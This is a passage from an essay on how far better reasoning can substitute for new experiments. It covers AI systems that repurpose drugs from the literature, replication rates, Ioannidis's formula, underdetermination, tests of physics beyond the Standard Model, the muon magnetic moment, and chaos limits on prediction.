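The other successful target, a protein called BRD4, was easier to find. *Targeting Mechanotransduction at the Transcriptional Level* proposed it as a target for liver fibrosis in 2016. A 2017 review, *BRD4 inhibition for the treatment of pathological organ fibrosis*, describes three drugs that reduced the activity of nearly 30 scarring genes in liver cells. Peltz's laboratory tested one of them, JQ1. Steven O'Reilly, a scientist at the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told *New Scientist* that the AI's drugs were already well known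 to act against fibrosis.

O'Reilly's criticism seems right about novelty, but the AI was still useful for deciding which published ideas to test next. Peltz had chosen his own two targets because more published work supported them, and both failed. It is still unclear how much vorinostat will help patients, because the laboratory added each drug at the same time as the chemical that causes scarring, whereas patients usually see a doctor after scars have formed. Peltz's group is now testing whether vorinostat can reduce existing scars.

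### Robin and a drug for the eye

FutureHouse's Robin also proposes treatments from the literature, and it analyses the laboratory results. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied the system to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten ways the disease might develop. It focused on cells at the back of the eye that normally swallow and clear away waste. After reviewing about 400 more papers, it proposed 30 existing drugs that might help these cells do this.

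FutureHouse's scientists tested the five top-ranked candidates. One of them, Y-27632, which blocks the enzyme ROCK, made the cells swallow more. Robin then used these results to suggest more drugs. The scientists tested ten, and the best was ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that Japanese doctors already use for glaucoma.

The estimate of ripasudil's effect depends on who analysed the data. Robin calculated that the drug raised the cells' uptake 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. An analyst has to decide which signals come from healthy single cells and which from debris, and Ghareeb and colleagues note that human analysts also differ in this choice. The cells were also given fluorescent beads to swallow instead of the fragments of light-sensing cells that Robin had recommended, because the fragments were harder to get.

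Much of the idea was already in print. Other scientists had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease, in which abnormal blood vessels grow. One of the papers Robin found had shown that Y-27632 helps sluggish cells from human donors swallow more. Ali Ghareeb, an eye doctor at FutureHouse, argues in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that the wet and dry forms differ in their genetic risks and diverge as they progress. This supports the claim that nobody had proposed ripasudil for the dry form, but the proposal was still close to published results. Swanson's went further beyond the literature, because no paper had connected fish oil with any form of Raynaud's.

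In May 2026, *Nature* published papers on both systems. The one on Robin includes a stronger candidate for a new idea, which is that an experimental drug called KL001 might improve waste clearance by changing the cells' daily rhythm. In an update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) say that, to their knowledge, no one had proposed this mechanism before. They work at FutureHouse, so an independent search of the literature would be more convincing. Any treatment from either system still has to pass preclinical tests and clinical trials, as Nature Asia notes.

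Both systems depend on useful connections having gone unnoticed for years. Ghareeb and colleagues give the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug that also protects hearing by blocking a particular enzyme. Scientists knew by 2010 that the drug blocks this enzyme, but they discovered that it protects hearing only ten years later, by testing many drugs at once. This suggests that a good reader could have found the connection a decade earlier, but the example was chosen with hindsight, and we don't know how many equally plausible connections would have failed the same test.

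### Answers that people had lost

Sometimes the literature contains the whole answer and people have forgotten it. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the problems Paul Erdős posed. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems on the list. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation. "Open" on his site meant that he personally knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found papers that contained the solutions, one of them about 20 years old.

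The searches were useful even though the announcement was wrong, because they could save mathematicians months of work on a solved problem. Mathematicians could check the old solutions by reading them, but a biologist who finds an old paper on vorinostat can't be nearly as sure that its result is right.

### How often published results fail

Several groups have measured this by repeating published experiments.

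| Project | What it repeated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amgen (2012) | 53 "landmark" papers in cancer research | 6 confirmed (11%) |
| Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology (2021) | 50 experiments from 23 papers | 46% of effects passed more tests of success than they failed |
| Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2025) | 47 experiments in laboratory biology | 15–45% successful, depending on the test |
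| SCORE | 274 claims from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences | 55% of claims and 49% of papers successful |

The drug company Amgen tried to confirm the results of 53 papers to learn which it could build on. When its scientists could not confirm a paper, they contacted the original laboratory and sometimes repeated the experiment there. Amgen has never published a full list of the papers, so outsiders can't check its verdicts. The papers were also unusually novel, and surprising claims are more likely to be wrong. Citation counts did not predict which results Amgen could confirm. Among papers in the most prestigious journals, those it could not confirm had 248 citations on average, and those it confirmed had 231.

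The cancer biology project was more open. Its scientists planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers but completed only 50. None of the papers described any of the 193 experiments in enough detail for the scientists to design a repeat without asking the authors, and about a third of the authors were unhelpful or did not reply. An AI that works only from journals would lack the same details. The typical effect was 85% smaller in the repeat than in the original. The repeats confirmed 80% of the original findings of no effect, compared with 40% of the positive findings.

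The Brazilian project chose its experiments at random from papers by Brazilian laboratories that used three common methods, so its figures describe ordinary research better than Amgen's do. The original effects were on average 60% larger than those in the repeats. SCORE, which the US defence research agency DARPA funded, shows that the problem extends beyond biology.

A failed repeat doesn't prove that the first result was false. Cells from two suppliers can behave differently, and a technician may be new to the method. In the Brazilian project, a committee rejected about a third of the repeats as invalid. Even so, a result that appears in only one laboratory is of little use to someone who wants to combine it with results from elsewhere.

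### Ioannidis's formula

In 2005 John Ioannidis, a medical researcher now at Stanford, explained why many published findings could be false even if everyone was honest. Let *R* be the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that scientists test in some field. The *power* of a study is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. The threshold, α (alpha), is its chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist. The share of positive findings that are true is then

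power × *R* / (power × *R* + α).

Suppose *R* is 0.1, power is 0.5 and α is 0.05. Out of 1,100 hypotheses, 100 are true and 1,000 are false. The studies detect 50 of the true ones and mistakenly report 50 of the false ones (5%) as true, so only half of the positive findings are true.

Each positive result multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by power divided by α, which here is 10, or 3.3 bits of evidence. One result moves the odds from 10 to 1 against the hypothesis to even. If a reader finds a second, independent positive result, the odds rise to 10 to 1 in favour, a probability of 91%.

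Ioannidis also allowed for bias, such as trying several analyses and publishing the best. If bias turns 10% of the results that would have been negative into positive ones, the example gives 55 true positive findings and 145 false ones, so only 27.5% are true.

The formula is sound, but nobody knows *R* for most fields. It is high when a company tests whether a slightly altered drug still works, and low when scientists scan thousands of genes for a link to a disease. In 2014 the statisticians Leah Jager and Jeffrey Leek estimated from results published in leading medical journals that only 14% of the positive ones were false. Critics replied that Jager and Leek had taken the results from abstracts, and that scientists choose which results to put there. The replication projects suggest that in laboratory biology, at least, much more than 14% of positive results are false.

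### Chains and webs of claims

Errors matter more when an argument combines several results. If a hypothesis depends on five independent claims, each 60% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Reasoning more carefully about what follows from the claims can't raise that chance unless it reveals which of them are wrong.

An argument with several routes to its conclusion is much safer than an argument with one. Suppose fish oil could help Raynaud's through viscosity, platelets or blood vessels, and any one of these would be enough. Each route requires two claims to be true, and each claim is 60% likely. If all the claims are independent, a single route has a 36% chance of holding, and at least one of the three has a 74% chance. But the routes may all depend on the same few laboratories, which would make them less independent than they look. Even if every claim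 is true, the effect may be too small to help anyone.

Some retellings of Swanson's own case contain errors. *Scientometric analysis and knowledge mapping of literature-based discovery (1986-2020)* states that Raynaud's lowers blood viscosity, but Swanson argued that it is associated with high viscosity. A program that combined this error with the correct claim that fish oil lowers viscosity would conclude that fish oil makes Raynaud's worse. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (2025) reverses both claims, so its errors cancel out and fish oil still appears to help. A careful reader could correct both papers by checking Swanson's original.

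### Can a careful reader spot the weak papers?

The 8% calculation treats every claim as equally doubtful, but some papers show signs of being less reliable, such as small samples, surprising conclusions and results that barely pass the threshold. An analysis of four replication projects in psychology, economics and other social sciences tested whether people can use such clues. Before each replication, researchers traded shares that paid out if it succeeded. The final prices predicted the outcome correctly for 73% of 103 findings. In 2020 Yang Yang and colleagues reported that a computer model trained on the wording of 96 psychology papers did about as well.

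A reader's imperfect judgment of which claims are true still helps a good deal. If 60% of claims are true and the reader judges both true and false ones correctly 73% of the time, then 80% of the claims the reader accepts are true. Five accepted claims would all be true 33% of the time, compared with 8% for five unfiltered claims. The reader would also reject 27% of the true claims.

An AI could check papers for some kinds of errors more thoroughly than people have time to. When Michèle Nuijten and colleagues used a program to check three decades of psychology papers, they found that about half contained at least one statistical result that didn't match the other numbers reported with it. In one paper in eight, the mismatch could have changed the conclusion.

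It is less clear that forecasts work in laboratory biology. On average, cancer researchers gave an early group of experiments from the cancer biology project a 75% chance of reaching statistical significance again, but none of the first five did. A better reasoner might have done better, but an experiment may fail to replicate because of something the paper doesn't mention, such as a contaminated cell line.

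### Missing results and invented ones

Readers also can't weigh results that nobody published. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared journal articles on antidepressants with the FDA's records of 74 trials. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of these. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published as if they were positive, and only 3 were published as failures. The journals therefore showed 48 successes in 51 trials, or 94%, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

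Turner's team recovered the missing results by reading the FDA's files, but no regulator keeps the results of most laboratory experiments. An AI could infer that some results were missing if small studies with weak effects were rarer than expected, but it could not tell which experiments had failed or why. Publishing more negative results would therefore let an AI learn more from the literature, and would cost far less than repeating the experiments.

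Fabricated papers are also a growing problem. Paper mills are businesses that sell fake research to people who need publications. Reese Richardson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every 1.5 years, while the number of all papers doubled every 15 years. Language models make such papers easier to write and harder to recognise by their style.

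Reading a paper may not be enough to detect a good fake. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and journal editor, examined 526 clinical trials submitted to his journal. He found false data in 2% of the trials for which he had only the manuscript, and in 44% of those for which he also had a spreadsheet of each patient's results, often because blocks of numbers had been copied from one patient to another. Part of the gap arose because he asked for the spreadsheets of trials that already looked suspicious. Even so, for many of these trials the evidence of fraud was in the spreadsheet, which journals usually don't publish.

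## Theories that existing data cannot decide between, and the case of fundamental physics

Even a scientific literature free of errors would leave some questions open, because two or more theories can fit all the available data equally well. This is called *underdetermination*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an everyday example. Suppose we know only that someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples. A superintelligence could list the possible purchases faster than we could, but it would still need more evidence, such as the contents of the bag, to tell which one was made.

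Bayes' rule explains why. To find the odds between two theories after seeing some data, you multiply the odds you started with by the ratio of the theories' likelihoods:

odds after = odds before × (likelihood of theory 1 / likelihood of theory 2).

If both theories give the data the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. The reader's intelligence is not in the formula and affects only which theories they think of comparing and whether they work out the likelihoods correctly.

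### A correlation with two explanations

Suppose children who play violent video games more often are also more aggressive in the playground. The games could make them aggressive, or aggressive children could like the games more. If the relation is a straight line and all the random variation follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), we cannot tell these theories apart by observation, however many children we watch.

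In both theories, gaming and aggression are measured as differences from the average child. In the first, a child's aggression equals their gaming plus random variation, and gaming and the random variation each have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. In the second, aggression has a variance of 2, and a child's gaming equals half their aggression plus random variation with a variance of 0.5.

| | Games cause aggression | Aggression causes gaming |
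|---|---|---|
| Variance of gaming | 1 | 0.5² × 2 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Variance of aggression | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Covariance (how far the two vary together) | 1 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| Average aggression if experimenters set gaming to 3 | 3 | 0 |

The first three rows match. Together with the averages, they fix a Gaussian distribution completely, so both theories give any set of observations exactly the same probability. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) gives the general recipe. If Y equals α times X plus noise, then a theory in which Y causes X will match it perfectly if its slope is

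β = ασ_X² / (α²σ_X² + σ_E²),

where σ_X² is the variance of X and σ_E² is the variance of the noise. In the example α and both variances are 1, so β is one half.

The last row of the table describes a *discriminating experiment*, one whose outcome rival theories predict differently. Researchers pick some children at random and have them play three units more than average. Each child then provides at least 3.4 bits of evidence on average, so ten children provide at least 34 bits, while ten million children whom researchers only watch provide none.

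One such experiment separates the two theories in the table, but there may be other theories. If bullying makes children both more aggressive and keener on games, assigning them more games would leave their aggression unchanged, as the second theory also predicts. Researchers would need another experiment to separate the bullying theory from the second theory.

Good design can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) studied how many experiments are needed to find every causal relation among *N* variables when there are no hidden causes or feedback loops. If each experiment randomises one variable, as many as *N* − 1 may be needed. If each can randomise any number of variables at once, log₂(*N*) + 1 are always enough. For 1,024 variables, this lowers the maximum from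 1,023 experiments to 11, but in the worst case no reasoner could manage with fewer than 11.

Some ties between theories are also less exact than they look. Suppose gaming and the random variation in aggression are each spread evenly between two limits instead of following a bell curve. If games cause aggression, a plot of children's aggression against their gaming fills a slanted parallelogram. The range of aggression is the same at every level of gaming, but the range of gaming narrows towards the highest and lowest levels of aggression. The theory that aggression causes gaming can't produce this shape, because it assumes that the random variation in gaming is the same at every level of aggression. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) explains that for linear relations the tie is exact only when the cause and the random variation both follow bell curves. Careful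 analysis could therefore find the direction of cause in data that seemed to fit both theories equally well.

An extra assumption can also break the tie. *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances* (2012) proves that the causes can be worked out from Gaussian data if every variable has the same amount of random variation. In the example, this assumption would favour the theory that games cause aggression, because its two variances are both 1, while its rival's are 2 and 0.5. But the conclusion depends on the assumption being true, and measuring aggression on a different scale would change the variances.

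### Duhem, Quine and the theories nobody has conceived

An experiment for which two theories predict different results can settle less than it seems to. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that scientists can only test hypotheses in groups. For example, the theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, while the wave theory implied the opposite. Léon Foucault's experiment showed that light is slower in water. Duhem argued that this showed only that the particle theory and its supporting assumptions could not all be true, so physicists could have kept the particle theory and changed one of the assumptions. Le Verrier faced the same choice when the orbits of Uranus and Mercury did not match Newtonian predictions. He proposed an unseen planet in both cases and was right only about Uranus.

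The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, and then sees none, can keep the belief by deciding that she is on the wrong street or hallucinating. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that this only shows what a person could believe, not what it would be reasonable to believe. Bayes' rule supports Laudan, because a hallucination would explain the missing houses but was very improbable to begin with. Quine could answer that our rules for judging what is reasonable are also beliefs that we might revise. But physicists who disagree about a theory usually share these rules, so in practice few of their disputes stay open for this reason.

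Some theories agree about everything that anyone could ever observe. In Newton's physics, the whole universe could be at rest or drifting at a constant speed, and no measurement would reveal which. This kind of agreement does little harm, because a physicist can drop the claim about drifting without losing any predictions. Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that other theories that match the same data today may not always do so, because new instruments change what people can observe and new background knowledge changes what each theory predicts. Around 1900, for instance, some physicists thought atoms were only a convenient fiction, but measurements of tiny particles jiggling in water later convinced nearly all of them that atoms were real. This is a good reason for optimism about science in the long run, but a weaker reason for optimism about progress without new measurements.

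Kyle Stanford, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, worries more about theories that nobody has conceived. The evidence for Descartes's mechanics supported Newton's equally well before anyone had thought of Newton's, and it also supported relativity. Stanford argues that this has happened so often, in so many fields, that today's best theories probably have equally good rivals that we haven't thought of. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, replies that Stanford has not shown such rivals to be likely. There are also many more scientists now, so they may have got better at exploring the alternatives.

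A superintelligence would be well placed to deal with Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives, since thinking of theories is cognitive work. But it could not use existing data to decide between theories that make those data equally likely.

| Situation | What better reasoning can do |
|---|---|
| Nobody has thought of the right theory | Find it |
| The theories disagree about existing data, but nobody has done the calculation | Do the calculation and choose |
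| The theories agree about existing data but not about some possible experiment | Identify the experiment, which somebody must then carry out |
| The theories agree about every possible observation | Drop the claims that make no difference |

Finding new theories can also increase the number that existing data cannot decide between. A physicist who knows of only one theory that fits the data may feel sure of it, but a superintelligence that has found fifty would be right to feel less sure of any one of them.

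### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The data can't explain this preference, so Carrier's *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube* treats such choices as a way to find out what scientists value.

Part of the preference follows from likelihood. Suppose one theory predicts that a quantity is exactly 43, while another gives equal probability to every whole number from 1 to 100. A measurement of 43 has a probability of 1 under the first theory and 1/100 under the second, so it favours the first by 6.6 bits. A theory with more adjustable numbers fits more possible results, so fitting the actual one is weaker evidence for it.

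The rest of the preference for simple theories depends on the assumption that the world is simple, which Solomonoff induction builds into its starting weights. This assumption has worked well in much of physics, and *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) suggests why. What happens at one scale of size or energy often has little effect on other scales, so physicists could find a short law for each scale separately. In many solids, and in much of chemistry and biology, the scales can't be separated, and there may be no short law to find. Simplicity is therefore fallible evidence for a theory, and a superintelligence would have no better guarantee than we do that the simplest theory is true.

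### Particle physics when theory was ahead

Physicists completed the main parts of the Standard Model in the 1970s. It describes all the known particles and every known force except gravity. Theorists have since had decades to think about what lies beyond it, while experiments have produced few surprises.

Theory has sometimes been far ahead of experiment. In 1973 Makoto Kobayashi and Toshihide Maskawa tried to explain a slight difference between matter and antimatter that an experiment had revealed nine years earlier. They showed that six kinds of quark would allow such a difference, although physicists then had evidence for only three. Experimenters found the other three between 1974 and 1995.

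The Higgs boson took longer to find. In 1964 Peter Higgs and several other theorists proposed a field that gives certain particles their mass, and Higgs pointed out that the field should have its own particle. Shalyt and colleagues count this proposal among the advances that began with abstract principles instead of data. Experimenters found the particle in 2012 at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva. The theory didn't predict the particle's mass, but for any given mass it predicted how often the particle would decay in each way, so the experimenters knew what to look for.

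Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and the LIGO detectors in the United States first recorded one in 2015. It came from two merging black holes and changed the length of the detectors' four-kilometre arms by less than a hundredth of the width of a proton. Einstein was right, but nobody could be sure until engineers had built a machine that was impossible in 1916.

### A failed prediction and two stalemates

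Similar reasoning led to a beautiful theory that was wrong. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed the simplest *grand unified theory*, in which the three forces of the Standard Model are parts of a single force. It explained why the electric charges of the proton and the electron cancel exactly. It also implied that protons decay, with an average lifetime of at most about 10^31 years.

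Physicists can test this without waiting that long by watching many protons at once. The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan monitors about 22,500 tonnes of water, which contain about 7.5 × 10^33 protons. If protons lasted 10^31 years on average, about 750 of them would decay there every year. Earlier detectors ruled out the simplest theory in the 1980s, and Super-Kamiokande has found no convincing evidence of proton decay since it began operating in 1996. For the decay that the simplest theory made most likely, the average lifetime must be more than 10^34 years.

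More complicated unified theories remain possible because they predict longer lifetimes. The detector did make a different major discovery in 1998, when its measurements showed that neutrinos have mass, which the original Standard Model did not allow for.

Supersymmetry, a theory in which every known particle has a heavier partner, has neither succeeded nor clearly failed. Many theorists expected the LHC to find some of these partners, because partners not much heavier than the Higgs boson would explain why the Higgs boson is so light. The LHC has found none. Its searches rule out masses up to about 16 times that of the Higgs boson for some types of partner, under common assumptions about how they decay.

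How much this counts against supersymmetry depends on how likely a theorist thought it was that the partners, if they existed, were within the LHC's reach. A theorist who put the chance at 90% should now shift the odds tenfold against the theory, or by 3.3 bits. One who put it at 50% should shift them only twofold. The theory doesn't fix the partners' masses, so the two theorists can agree about all the data and still disagree about supersymmetry.

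String theory is even harder to test. It replaces particles with tiny vibrating strings, and it includes gravity. But it needs extra dimensions of space. By a common estimate, these could be curled up in 10^500 ways, and each would lead to different particles and forces.

Physicists have measured the constants of particle physics and cosmology to perhaps 250 digits in total, on a generous count. If the 10^500 solutions were spread evenly over the possible values, about 10^250 of them would match every digit. A superintelligence that could calculate the consequences of each solution still could not tell which of these describes our universe. Observing strings directly may also require energies about a million billion times what the LHC can reach.

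Reasoning could still help. Some theorists suspect that most of the supposed solutions are mathematically inconsistent, and proving this would shorten the list without any experiment. The remaining solutions might also share a feature that experimenters could look for.

### The muon's magnetism

For about 20 years, the best hint of something beyond the Standard Model came from the muon, a heavier relative of the electron that behaves like a tiny magnet. The strength of this magnet, called *g*, would be exactly 2 if the muon were alone in empty space. In quantum theory, other particles appear and vanish around the muon and raise *g* by about 0.1%. Particles that no collider has produced would also affect *g*, so physicists look for them by comparing the measured and predicted values of (*g* − 2)/2, called the *anomaly*.

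*BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hint grew and then disappeared. A measurement at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States differed from the prediction by more than three sigma, where one sigma is the typical size of a random error. Fermilab, another American laboratory, later confirmed the measurement and raised the difference to 4.2 sigma. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 30,000 tries.

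*Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) reports Fermilab's final measurement of the muon's magnetism. The team stored muons in a magnetic ring about seven metres in radius and measured how fast their magnetic axes rotated. Physicists outside the team kept the exact speed of the experiment's clock secret until the analysis was complete, so nobody could steer the answer. The result is accurate to 127 parts per billion and agrees with the earlier ones.

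The prediction changed instead. The hardest part to calculate is the contribution of particles affected by the strong force. Physicists used to work this out from collisions between electrons and positrons that produce such particles. They can also calculate it from the theory of the strong force by simulating a small region of space and time as a lattice of points, but for years the errors were too large for the results to be useful.

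| Quantity | Value (× 10^−11) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Strong-force part, from collision data (2020) | 6,931 | 40 |
| Strong-force part, from lattice calculations (2025) | 7,132 | 61 |
| Whole anomaly, predicted (2025) | 116,592,033 | 62 |
| Whole anomaly, measured (2025) | 116,592,071.5 | 14.5 |

Stokes and colleagues' group made its calculation 3.4 times as precise in 2020. The largest error in its earlier work came from simulating a box only 6 femtometres wide (a proton is about 1.7 femtometres across), so the group also simulated a box 11 femtometres wide. To its surprise, the new result was close to the value the muon experiments implied. In 2024 the group used a finer lattice, which made the calculation 1.6 times as precise as in 2020. It also multiplied its data by secret random numbers to hide the result until the analysis was finished. Two other groups obtained similar results.

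*The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) adopted the lattice value in the field's official prediction. This value is 201 units higher than the older one (*Precision Muon Physics*, 2026). The measurement now exceeds the prediction by 38 units, with an uncertainty of 63, so there is no sign of unknown particles. The evidence that had seemed to favour a new theory came from a wrong number in the older prediction.

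The calculation did not explain why the collision data had given a different answer. A more recent collision experiment, CMD-3, disagrees with the earlier ones so strongly that Aliberti and colleagues decided they could not sensibly combine the results. *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD* (Beltran, Conigli and colleagues, 2026) calculated a related, smaller contribution and found it 4.6 sigma away from the value based on the older collision data. *Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2026) argues that a missing correction to the collision data could account for most of the disagreement, in which case more reasoning might resolve this puzzle too.

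The prediction is now more than four times as uncertain as the measurement. Physicists could therefore learn more from Fermilab's existing muon measurements by improving their calculations. They might find a new discrepancy or closer agreement. For now, theory and computing are mostly what limit progress.

### Too little data or too few ideas

One reading of this history, Amodei's, is that particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. The muon case supports this reading, because the better calculation removed one of the few clues they had.

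Physicists may instead have enough data and lack the right idea. The Standard Model doesn't include gravity or any particle that could make up dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity holds galaxies together. Einstein used existing data to solve a similar problem, the conflict between Newton's gravity and his own special relativity.

The Standard Model also contains at least 19 numbers that physicists have to measure because no theory predicts them. The muon, for example, is 206.7682827 times as heavy as the electron, with an uncertainty of about 22 parts per billion. The existing measurement would provide about 25 bits of evidence for a theory that predicted this number without adjustable parameters.

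Physicists may already have such a clue. In the early 1980s the Japanese physicist Yoshio Koide noticed a pattern in the masses of the electron, the muon and a heavier relative, the tau. If you add the three masses and divide by the square of the sum of their square roots, you get almost exactly 2/3. The measured mass of the tau was then slightly too high for this formula, but later measurements lowered it to the value the formula requires, and the match is now good to about one part in 100,000. Nobody has found an accepted explanation. A match this close provides about 17 bits of evidence, but someone who tried 100,000 formulas would expect to find one by luck.

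Shalyt and colleagues suggest a test that could help distinguish the two readings. Developers could train an AI only on physics from before 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, or place it in artificial worlds with hidden laws. If it succeeded in these tests but found nothing comparable in today's physics, that would suggest the remaining theories are too complicated or too hard to test. The proposal is sensible, but the result would be ambiguous. The physics of 1911 included measurements of Mercury's orbit, which could confirm the right theory as soon as somebody found it. An AI that did well on the physics of 1911 and badly on that of 2026 might lack similar data, or might just face a much harder problem.

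Whether physicists lack data or ideas probably depends on the question. For dark matter, theorists already have many candidates that explain the gravitational evidence about equally well, so they mainly need a detection. For the mass ratios, physicists have precise data but lack ideas to explain them. For gravity at the smallest scales, they seem to lack both data and ideas.

### AI in theoretical physics in 2026

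AI systems have begun to solve real problems in theoretical physics. Several involve scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate the probability of each outcome of a collision. According to *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (2026), GPT-5.2 guessed a formula for a special class of collisions between gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. The formula holds for any number of gluons. Another AI model proved it, and researchers then checked it by hand.

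A similar project concerned how waves on deep water scatter when they meet along a line. The formula for this scattering changes from one range of frequencies to the next, but physicists working with an AI found a single formula that covers every range. *Surface Water Wave Scattering and the Hydrotope* (2026) reports that the AI also recognised the same expression in the mathematics of splines, which are smooth curves made by joining simpler ones. The physicists thought this ability to connect distant fields might partly explain how the AI found the formula.

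Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2026), in *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery*, used Google's Gemini Deep Think to calculate the gravitational waves from cosmic strings, which are hypothetical, extremely thin defects in space that could be left over from the early universe. An earlier attempt with AI had produced only approximate solutions for some cases. The new system derived exact solutions and checked them numerically.

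All three results are implications of existing theories, and none of them shows which theory is correct. The cosmic-string result comes closest, because astronomers can use its precise prediction to search for a signal. But they would still have to do the search to learn anything about whether cosmic strings exist.

AI has chosen between models on a smaller scale. Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, gave an AI agent measurements of light from a defect in a crystal of boron nitride. The agent found a model of the defect that fits the data better than the published ones. This is a clear case of a reasoner getting more out of existing data, but the rival models differ only over the details of one defect, not over the laws of physics. Reed and colleagues warn that such models are approximations and that people have to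 check them against further measurements.

Shalyt and colleagues conclude that no AI has yet discovered a new principle or mathematical framework in physics. They think the main obstacle is judging which of many new ideas is worth years of work, because physicists rarely write down how they do this and AI systems therefore have little chance to learn it from text. Their assessment is from July, and AI has since progressed in mathematics, so the obstacle may not last.

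They also describe a computer search for rival theories. Physicists usually start with a theory of very high energies and work out what it implies at the lower energies they can reach. The search instead starts with a low-energy theory and looks for high-energy theories that reduce to it. It could find theories that nobody had conceived, as Stanford would hope. But every theory it finds reduces to the same low-energy theory, so physicists would need experiments at higher energies or more precise measurements to choose among them.

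## Where physical systems can be calculated and where they must be observed

Physicists don't know what lies beyond the Standard Model, but hardly anyone expects the answer to change our understanding of how a battery, a storm or a liver works. The known laws already cover these, so a strong enough reasoner might seem able to calculate their behavior without experiments. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything at one instant could work out the whole future and past.

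An intelligence that tried to predict physical systems by calculation alone would face three obstacles. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements grow until they ruin the prediction. Some systems may have no shortcut, so predicting them takes as many steps as the systems themselves go through. And an exact calculation in quantum mechanics can need more memory than any computer could have. The intelligence would also need facts that don't follow from any law, such as which proteins a cell contains.

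### Chaos and the value of better measurements

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is δ (delta) and errors grow at a rate λ (lambda), the error after a time *t* is δe^(λ*t*). A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest we can tolerate, Δ, which happens after a time

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Suppose the errors in a forecast double every two days. They grow a thousandfold in about ten doublings, so measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about 20 days. Extending it by another 20 days would take measurements a million times more precise than the original ones. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) calls these logarithmic returns. A better reasoner could combine old measurements into a more precise estimate of the starting state, but the forecast would still lengthen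 only with the logarithm of the gain in precision.

Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the table's round bumpers. After 12 bounces the uncertainty is about 240 million times larger, so an initial error the size of an atom has become as large as a bumper.

The planets' orbits are chaotic too, but errors in predicting them grow much more slowly. *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012) reports that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's initial position grows to only 150 metres after 10 million years, but to 150 million kilometres, the Earth's distance from the Sun, after 100 million years. Because the error grows tenfold every 10 million years, measuring the Earth's position a million times more accurately, to within 0.015 millimetres, would extend the prediction by only 60 million years.

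For longer periods, astronomers run many simulations from slightly different starting positions and count how often each outcome occurs. *Terminal instability of the Solar System triggered by stochastic solar mass loss* (2026) cites a probability of about 1% that Mercury's orbit becomes unstable during the Sun's lifetime. The results also depend on what astronomers include in the simulations. *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future* (2025) argues that passing stars make the inner planets' orbits drift faster. *No influence of passing stars on paleoclimate reconstructions* (2025) finds no such effect over the past 56 million years and attributes an earlier, contrary result to a simplified model that left out the Moon. More careful calculation could settle that dispute, but astronomers have to observe which stars are approaching the Solar System.

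### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Meteorologists have long thought that nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day more than about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated it from an early computer model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days.

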